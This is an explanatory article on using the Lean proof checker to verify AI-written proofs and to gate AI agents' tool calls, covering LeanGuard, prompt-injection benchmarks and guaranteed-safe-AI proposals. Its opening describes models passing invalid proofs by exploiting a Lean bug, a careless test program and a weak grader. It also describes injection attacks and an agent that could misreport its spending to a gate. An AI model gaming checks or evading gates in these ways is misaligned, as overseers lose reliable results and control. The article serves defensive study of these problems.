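The retrained model cheated less and produced more valid proofs. The researchers say the new grader effectively suppressed cheating, but 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old tests (29 per cent) still failed the new one.

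This can happen without any intent to cheat, because an invalid attempt that gets past the grader by luck earns the same reward as a valid proof. Breitner was describing agents that set out to exploit Lean, so these cases don't directly contradict him. Neither model broke the kernel. DeepSeek's relied on a bug elsewhere in Lean and on a careless test program, and LongCat's relied on a weak grader. `#print axioms` exposes fakes like DeepSeek's, and comparator guards against fakes like LongCat's by comparing the result with a trusted statement.

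Breitner can also report only exploits that someone has noticed. If a model found a bug shared by every checker in use, its false proof would look like a valid one. This would be hardest to detect for an open problem, where nobody yet knows the answer.

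## How was a 17-million-line machine-written proof checked?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper explaining the argument. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. The Lean community certified this proof the day after the announcement.

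The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, determine how far the number of primes up to a given size differs from its expected value. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that every zero has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions on Xena that people should ask about any AI-written Lean proof:

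1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began testing the code on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results up to 22:05 UTC that evening. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so a model from the company behind the proof helped to check it. But the results come from the proof checkers rather than the model, and Sutherland posted the files, logs and commands so that others could repeat the checks.

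### Is the statement right?

The theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. With the variables renamed and the hypotheses written with arrows, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The definition is the statement that a complex number z has real part 1/2 if the zeta function is 0 at z, z is not a trivial zero, and z is not 1. Without the condition about trivial zeros, the statement would be false. The condition z ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return something for every input.

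This is easy to read, but its meaning depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll developed the theory of this function in Mathlib, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They also proved a classic theorem of Dirichlet's about primes, which would probably have been impossible if the basic definitions were badly wrong. Their paper appeared more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have shaped the definition to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), adds that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition.

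Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, including a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that makes the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, the submission defines these four statements in a short file of its own, so readers have to check them separately. The joint statement explicitly certifies only the Riemann hypothesis.

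### Does the code compile?

The code consists of 175,187 files, called modules, averaging about 99 lines each. Sutherland's build finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

Compiling a project this large takes a powerful machine, because Lean has to run every tactic. For the Fermat proof, Buzzard had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about that proof until he had seen it compile. More cores help with the Riemann code because many of its modules don't depend on one another. The longest chain of modules that each import the previous one has only 203 links.

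Lean compiles proofs even if they contain `sorry`, so Sutherland ran `#print axioms` on the five theorems and found only the three standard axioms. This result also rules out any use of the compiled-code bug that Trail of Bits found. That bug was still present in Lean 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's code was built for.

### Does the code prove that statement?

The final theorem has the type `RiemannHypothesis`, but someone could have changed what that name means in many places across the 175,187 modules. For example, the theorem would be trivial if someone had swapped in a zeta function that is never 0. The proof's 17 million lines are too many for anyone to rule this out by reading, so people used a tool called comparator.

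Comparator needs a trusted file that states the theorem, called the challenge. The community wrote this file, which imports only Mathlib. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool checks that every declaration used in the statement is the same in the challenge and the submission. For `RiemannHypothesis`, these declarations include `riemannZeta`, the complex numbers used to define it, the real numbers used to build those, and so on down to the most basic definitions. Comparator would therefore report a mismatch if the submission used a different zeta function. It also always checks the definitions that the kernel treats specially, even if the statement doesn't mention them.

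The rest of the submission doesn't have to match anything, because it belongs to the proof. The comparison therefore covers much less material than the full proof. Sutherland's challenge file, which covers all five theorems, has 51,692 declarations and takes up 0.35 gigabytes when exported. The full proof has about 1.47 million declarations and takes up 61.6 gigabytes.

The comparison is reliable only if the challenge is correct. Lean's documentation warns users not to compile the submission first, because its code could alter the challenge file. Sutherland confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The exported challenge also matched one that another user had published.

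Comparator found that the statements matched and that the proof used only permitted axioms. Con-leche, which has its own separately written version of the comparison, confirmed all five theorems. Comparator's full run, which also sends the whole proof through the kernel, had not finished by the evening of 20 November.

### Is the proof valid?

The most important checks used the exported proof instead of the compiled project. The export is a long list of definitions, statements and proof terms, which a checker reads as data without running any of the project's code, so malicious code in the project couldn't interfere with these checks. If the exported file contains the right statement and a valid proof, the theorem is true, regardless of how the file was made.

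These were Sutherland's results on the evening of the release:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | compiled modules | accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel | export | still running, on one thread |
| nanoda | export | accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | export | accepted in 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | export | declined |
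| lean4lean | compiled modules | accepted all 175,187 |

No checker rejected the proof, which would have meant finding an error. The two shipped checkers declined because they didn't support one type in the proof, a reflexive inductive type. A constructor of such a type takes a function that returns values of the type being defined. The checker lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

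According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the official kernel, con-ron and several checkers written by outsiders in various programming languages had also accepted the export by the next day. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the false Collatz disproof in July, because con-leche and con-ron have correctness proofs and the two checkers that accepted that disproof do not.

The joint statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof. But checking it this quickly depended on the theorem being famous and on many volunteers with large computers. When Buzzard wrote his four questions, people had not yet answered all four for many of the results OpenAI released in October, although he had no reason to expect failures.

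### What rechecking costs

Anyone who trusts the exported files can recheck the proof without compiling it. The download is 7.7 gigabytes. Sutherland estimates that the full comparator check needs about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space, while con-leche alone needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. Both need more memory than most laptops have, but far less than Buzzard's borrowed machine had. Rechecking takes less computing than compiling because the export contains finished proof terms, so the tactics don't have to run again.

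Summed across all threads, nanoda used about 37 hours of computing time to check the proof, and con-leche used about three and a half. The official kernel can use only one thread for this check, so it takes much longer to finish.

External checkers were able to handle the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. But de Moura warned in October that they don't yet scale to the largest projects, and he mentions proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. If export size and memory use grew in proportion to the number of lines, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.5 terabytes, and con-leche would need nearly 3 terabytes of memory to check it. De Moura wants more compact binary exports, and incremental checking so that a small change to a library wouldn't require rechecking all of it.

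### Certified before anyone understood it

Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* predicted on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it. Alpöge had guided Claude through repeated attempts, but wrote that he could not keep up with it near the end. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, which is still too long for anyone to referee.

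Many mathematicians were impressed. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio called the proof "gorgeous" and wrote that it draws on essentially all the number theory of the past 50 years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof must be intelligible to people, which is an objection to calling the Lean code a proof but not a reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis.

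In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people have "digested" them. A result about the Euler equations for fluids comes first, with both a readable proof and a Lean version, and the Riemann proof comes last.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that on the same day Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a human-written attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later Vakil added that several people, using AI models, had reported problems in it. Masullo's draft, unlike Alpöge's Lean-checked proof, is written for people to read, but nobody has shown that its argument works.

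Readers quickly began to map the Lean code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

- Arithmetic gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The bound holds throughout certain ranges of numbers, and there are such ranges as far out as one likes.
- A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict that bound, so there is none.
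- The nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part less than 1/2 would have a partner on the other side, so all of them have real part exactly 1/2.

The project also wrote a separate Lean theorem that assumes the bound and concludes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Two kernels accepted it. Readers can use this theorem to study the last two steps, which are fairly well understood, separately from the bound, which is the hard part.

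Other guides to the proof are rougher. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador uses automatic text analysis to compare how widely this proof and others draw on different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. The interactive map of the modules also sorts them by field, but its classifier agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time.

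Nobody knows how long a proper explanation will take. Alpöge expects major simplifications almost immediately, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. One encouraging precedent is OpenAI's October release, which included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported within two weeks that experts had unpacked one of them. But OpenAI had released its results as papers, so those experts did not have to start from Lean code alone.

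A readable version of Alpöge's proof will need checking too. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the Lean proof that came with it. Lean's acceptance of the Lean proof therefore did not show that the written proof was correct. Similarly, the checks of November 2026 establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that an explanation written later is correct.

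## How much of an AI system's behaviour can be put under proof?

Many models are now agents, which means they can use tools, such as functions that pay a bill, change a booking or delete a file. People can discard a wrong proof, but a payment is hard to reverse, so an agent's actions have to be checked before it takes them.

The simplest arrangement is a gate between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and the gate runs it only with a proof that it satisfies a policy. Suppose a payment agent may spend at most 500 a day. In Lean the policy is a proposition about the amount already spent and the amount of the new payment:

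```
abbrev WithinLimit (spent amount : Nat) : Prop := spent + amount ≤ 500

example : WithinLimit 430 60 := by decide      -- 490 ≤ 500
example : ¬ WithinLimit 430 80 := by decide    -- 510 ≤ 500 is false
```

The agent has spent 430 today. A payment of 60 would bring the total to 490, so the proof exists and the payment goes through. A payment of 80 would bring it to 510, so no proof exists and the gate blocks the payment.

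The agent doesn't have to be honest or competent for this to work. The day starts with a total of 0, and each payment that passes leaves the total at 500 or less, so no sequence of payments can break the limit. But the gate has to take `spent` from the bank's ledger, because an agent that supplied the number itself could report 0. The gate also has to count each payment before it checks the next one. Otherwise two payments of 60, proposed at once, could each pass against a total of 430 and together bring it to 550.

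### A forged invoice for 60

Suppose the payment of 60 settles a forged invoice. The proof is still valid, because 430 + 60 is at most 500 whoever gets the money. The company can add a rule that the recipient's account must be on an approved list, which stops a forger with a new account but not an approved supplier who bills for goods that never arrived. A rule against that would need a trusted record of deliveries, and someone could falsify the record.

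Some conditions, such as whether an invoice looks suspicious, have no exact rule. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a training method for agents, uses Lean or Python code to check the properties of an agent's behaviour that a program can decide, and a language model to judge the rest. A guarantee that depends on the model's judgement may not hold if the model is wrong.

### A Lean gate in use

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a working gate for customer-service agents and similar systems. The gate takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, never from the agent's text. It allows a call if at least one rule permits it, the call meets every requirement, no rule forbids it and no necessary fact is missing. Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. LeanGuard also records each approved call before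 running it, which solves the problem of the two simultaneous payments.

LeanGuard's developers proved once, for every policy and every history, that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate logical definition of what the rules mean. For each call, the gate only has to run that program, not build a new proof. Compiling a Lean file for every call would be far too slow. When the researchers replayed old decisions as theorems, a file of up to 416 theorems took 43 to 50 seconds, nearly all of it spent loading Lean and Mathlib. They don't report how much delay the ordinary check adds.

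The tests of LeanGuard used five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and two benchmarks. One has 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, with policies that a model drafted and people corrected. The other tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent in its prompt or in material it reads.

| | No gate | LeanGuard, with reasons for each refusal |
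|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that changed something | at least 33 | 0 |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed in the attack benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The 0 follows from the design, because LeanGuard's own rules define which calls are forbidden. The small drop in completed customer-service tasks could be due to chance. When the gate refused calls without giving reasons, the completion rate fell to 68.9 per cent, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

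Across both versions of the gate, LeanGuard refused 1,702 calls in the customer-service tasks, some of them by mistake. It refused 164 only because two of its rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and another 72 because of a fault in the handling of prices. These 236 calls make up about 14 per cent of the refusals.

The large loss in the last row has a different cause. For the attack benchmark, the researchers let agents read data but not change it, so an agent couldn't book a trip or place a trade. The phone company's tasks rarely needed such changes. Its agents completed 75 per cent of harmless tasks with or without the gate, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent with it. In the other fields, some of the protection came from barring agents from changing data.

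LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. The customer-service tests also showed errors caused by bad inputs. A separate model turned conversations into records of the customer's consent, and it sometimes left out the customer's payment limit, so the gate applied the correct rule to an inaccurate record.

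Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the one it refused. If 430 has already been spent, it could change a payment of 80 to 70 and prove that the new payment is within the limit. In tests on past refusals, the search found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of their arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. A supplier who is owed 80 may not accept 70, so someone also has to specify which changes are acceptable.

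Sankar and colleagues compared LeanGuard with Progent, which uses symbolic constraints to limit an agent's tool calls. Calls that broke LeanGuard's rules took effect in 36 of 1,390 conversations with Progent and in 28 with no guard, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it judges calls by LeanGuard's rules, and Progent may have allowed these calls while correctly enforcing its own policy.

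### Proofs for every dangerous action

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend such gates to everything dangerous a powerful AI could do. Their main tool is proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s, in which software comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would run only code that has such a proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would operate only when given one. AI could write the programs and proofs, but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specifications.

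They expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and another system would turn the result into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this with a network that had learned to add. An automatic tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike most of what a language model does.

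Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently capable AI may find out how. This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. An attacker may also exploit something missing from the description, such as a hardware fault.

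### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods. Each has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, with a proof or with a bound on the probability of failure.

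For the payment agent, the world model is the rule that a payment of 60 adds 60 to the day's total. The specification is that the total stays at or below 500, and Lean is the verifier. To cover forged invoices, the world model would also have to include suppliers, deliveries and fraud.

The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from simulators that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from people's intuitions to a complete account of what people want. Ordinary testing ranks low as a verifier because it can find failures but can't rule out others.

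Even a valid safety proof guarantees little over a long period unless the world model it relies on is extremely accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the AI provably stays safe for n steps according to the model, it stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over the same number of steps would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

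### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work in fields such as energy and medicine while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs. The hope was that this would build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only in this way.

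ARIA's plan for Safeguarded AI has changed a great deal. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

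Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One reason for choosing cybersecurity is that in an earlier US project, verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems such as a helicopter.

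The programme runs until the end of 2027. One of its teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Other teams are developing theory and software for much larger proofs. This work is groundwork for the original vision. An AI that runs a supply chain under a guarantee would still need an accurate model of that supply chain.

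### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

To prove that a system stays within a payment limit, the only world model needed is one addition. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model that predicts its effects on a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

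Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part won't melt if its melting point is 60. The difficulty is finding limits that are both true and useful, since a model that allowed any temperature would also be correct but couldn't be used to prove anything about melting. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful limits of this kind are feasible "risible". Another commenter asks what such a limit would look like for human psychology, which matters if the aim is to stop an AI from manipulating people.

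In the same discussion, Omohundro instead suggests that a biosafety board could list the permitted DNA sequences, and a gate would check only that a requested sequence is on the list. This avoids modelling the human body, and the check is as simple as the one for the payment limit. But it guarantees less than the 2023 paper's proposal, in which an AI would refuse to produce a biochemical design unless the design was provably safe for humans. The gate would also block harmless new sequences until the board approved them.

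Critics have also objected that nobody can guarantee a failure rate of zero in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed safe AI requires a measurable limit on risk, not zero risk. This is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro promise systems that can't do certain kinds of harm at all.

When a guarantee depends on a world model, the system still needs monitoring while it runs, although Hatfield-Dodds argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The proof can't show whether the model still fits the world, so someone has to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their design for a self-driving car, which would switch to a backup system when an assumption failed.

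### Who defines harm?

A specification that forbids harmful advice needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to write, because people disagree about borderline cases and the effects of advice depend on many facts about the recipient. An easily measured substitute can also fail when an AI is optimised to meet it. If the specification counts only complaints, an AI could satisfy it by making complaints difficult to file.

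They suggest using several specifications at once, or strict ones that also rule out some harmless actions. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the AI should do. This is a good reason not to single out their approach, but it doesn't make such an account any easier to write. A tester can recognise a harmful answer that nobody wrote a rule for, whereas a proof covers only the harms in its specification. Ammann's plan treats the choice of specifications partly as a social problem of how people affected by a system can decide which risks are acceptable.

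### Networks too large to verify

Researchers can prove facts about small neural networks, such as limits on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Omohundro agrees with critics that such proofs are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the networks behind language models. A system can instead leave the network unverified and check what it proposes. LeanGuard shows that this can work, since its guarantee is the same for all five models.

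Proof works only for tasks with a formal test of what is acceptable. A commenter on Ammann's post asks what fraction of economically valuable work that includes, and nobody in the discussion gives a figure. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests extending proof to more tasks with agents that learn models of their surroundings in a form that a verifier can analyse, but presents this as a vision for future research.

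### What holds for digital actions

The strongest claim holds in software, where even a hostile model can't break a rule if the rule is precise, the facts it depends on are reliable and every action has to pass a check against it before it runs. A company can use such rules to cap spending, restrict access to records or require a customer's confirmation before a refund. Hatfield-Dodds, though sceptical of the larger programme, also supports using formal tools alongside existing safety methods.

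The tools have to be narrow enough for the gate to determine what each call will do. A payment function has one effect, but a general command line can do almost anything on a computer. In the attack benchmark, LeanGuard refused 2,728 general commands because it couldn't determine their effects. Coding agents use such commands constantly. To get this kind of guarantee for them, a company would have to replace the command line with more limited tools or confine the agent to a machine where no command can do serious damage.
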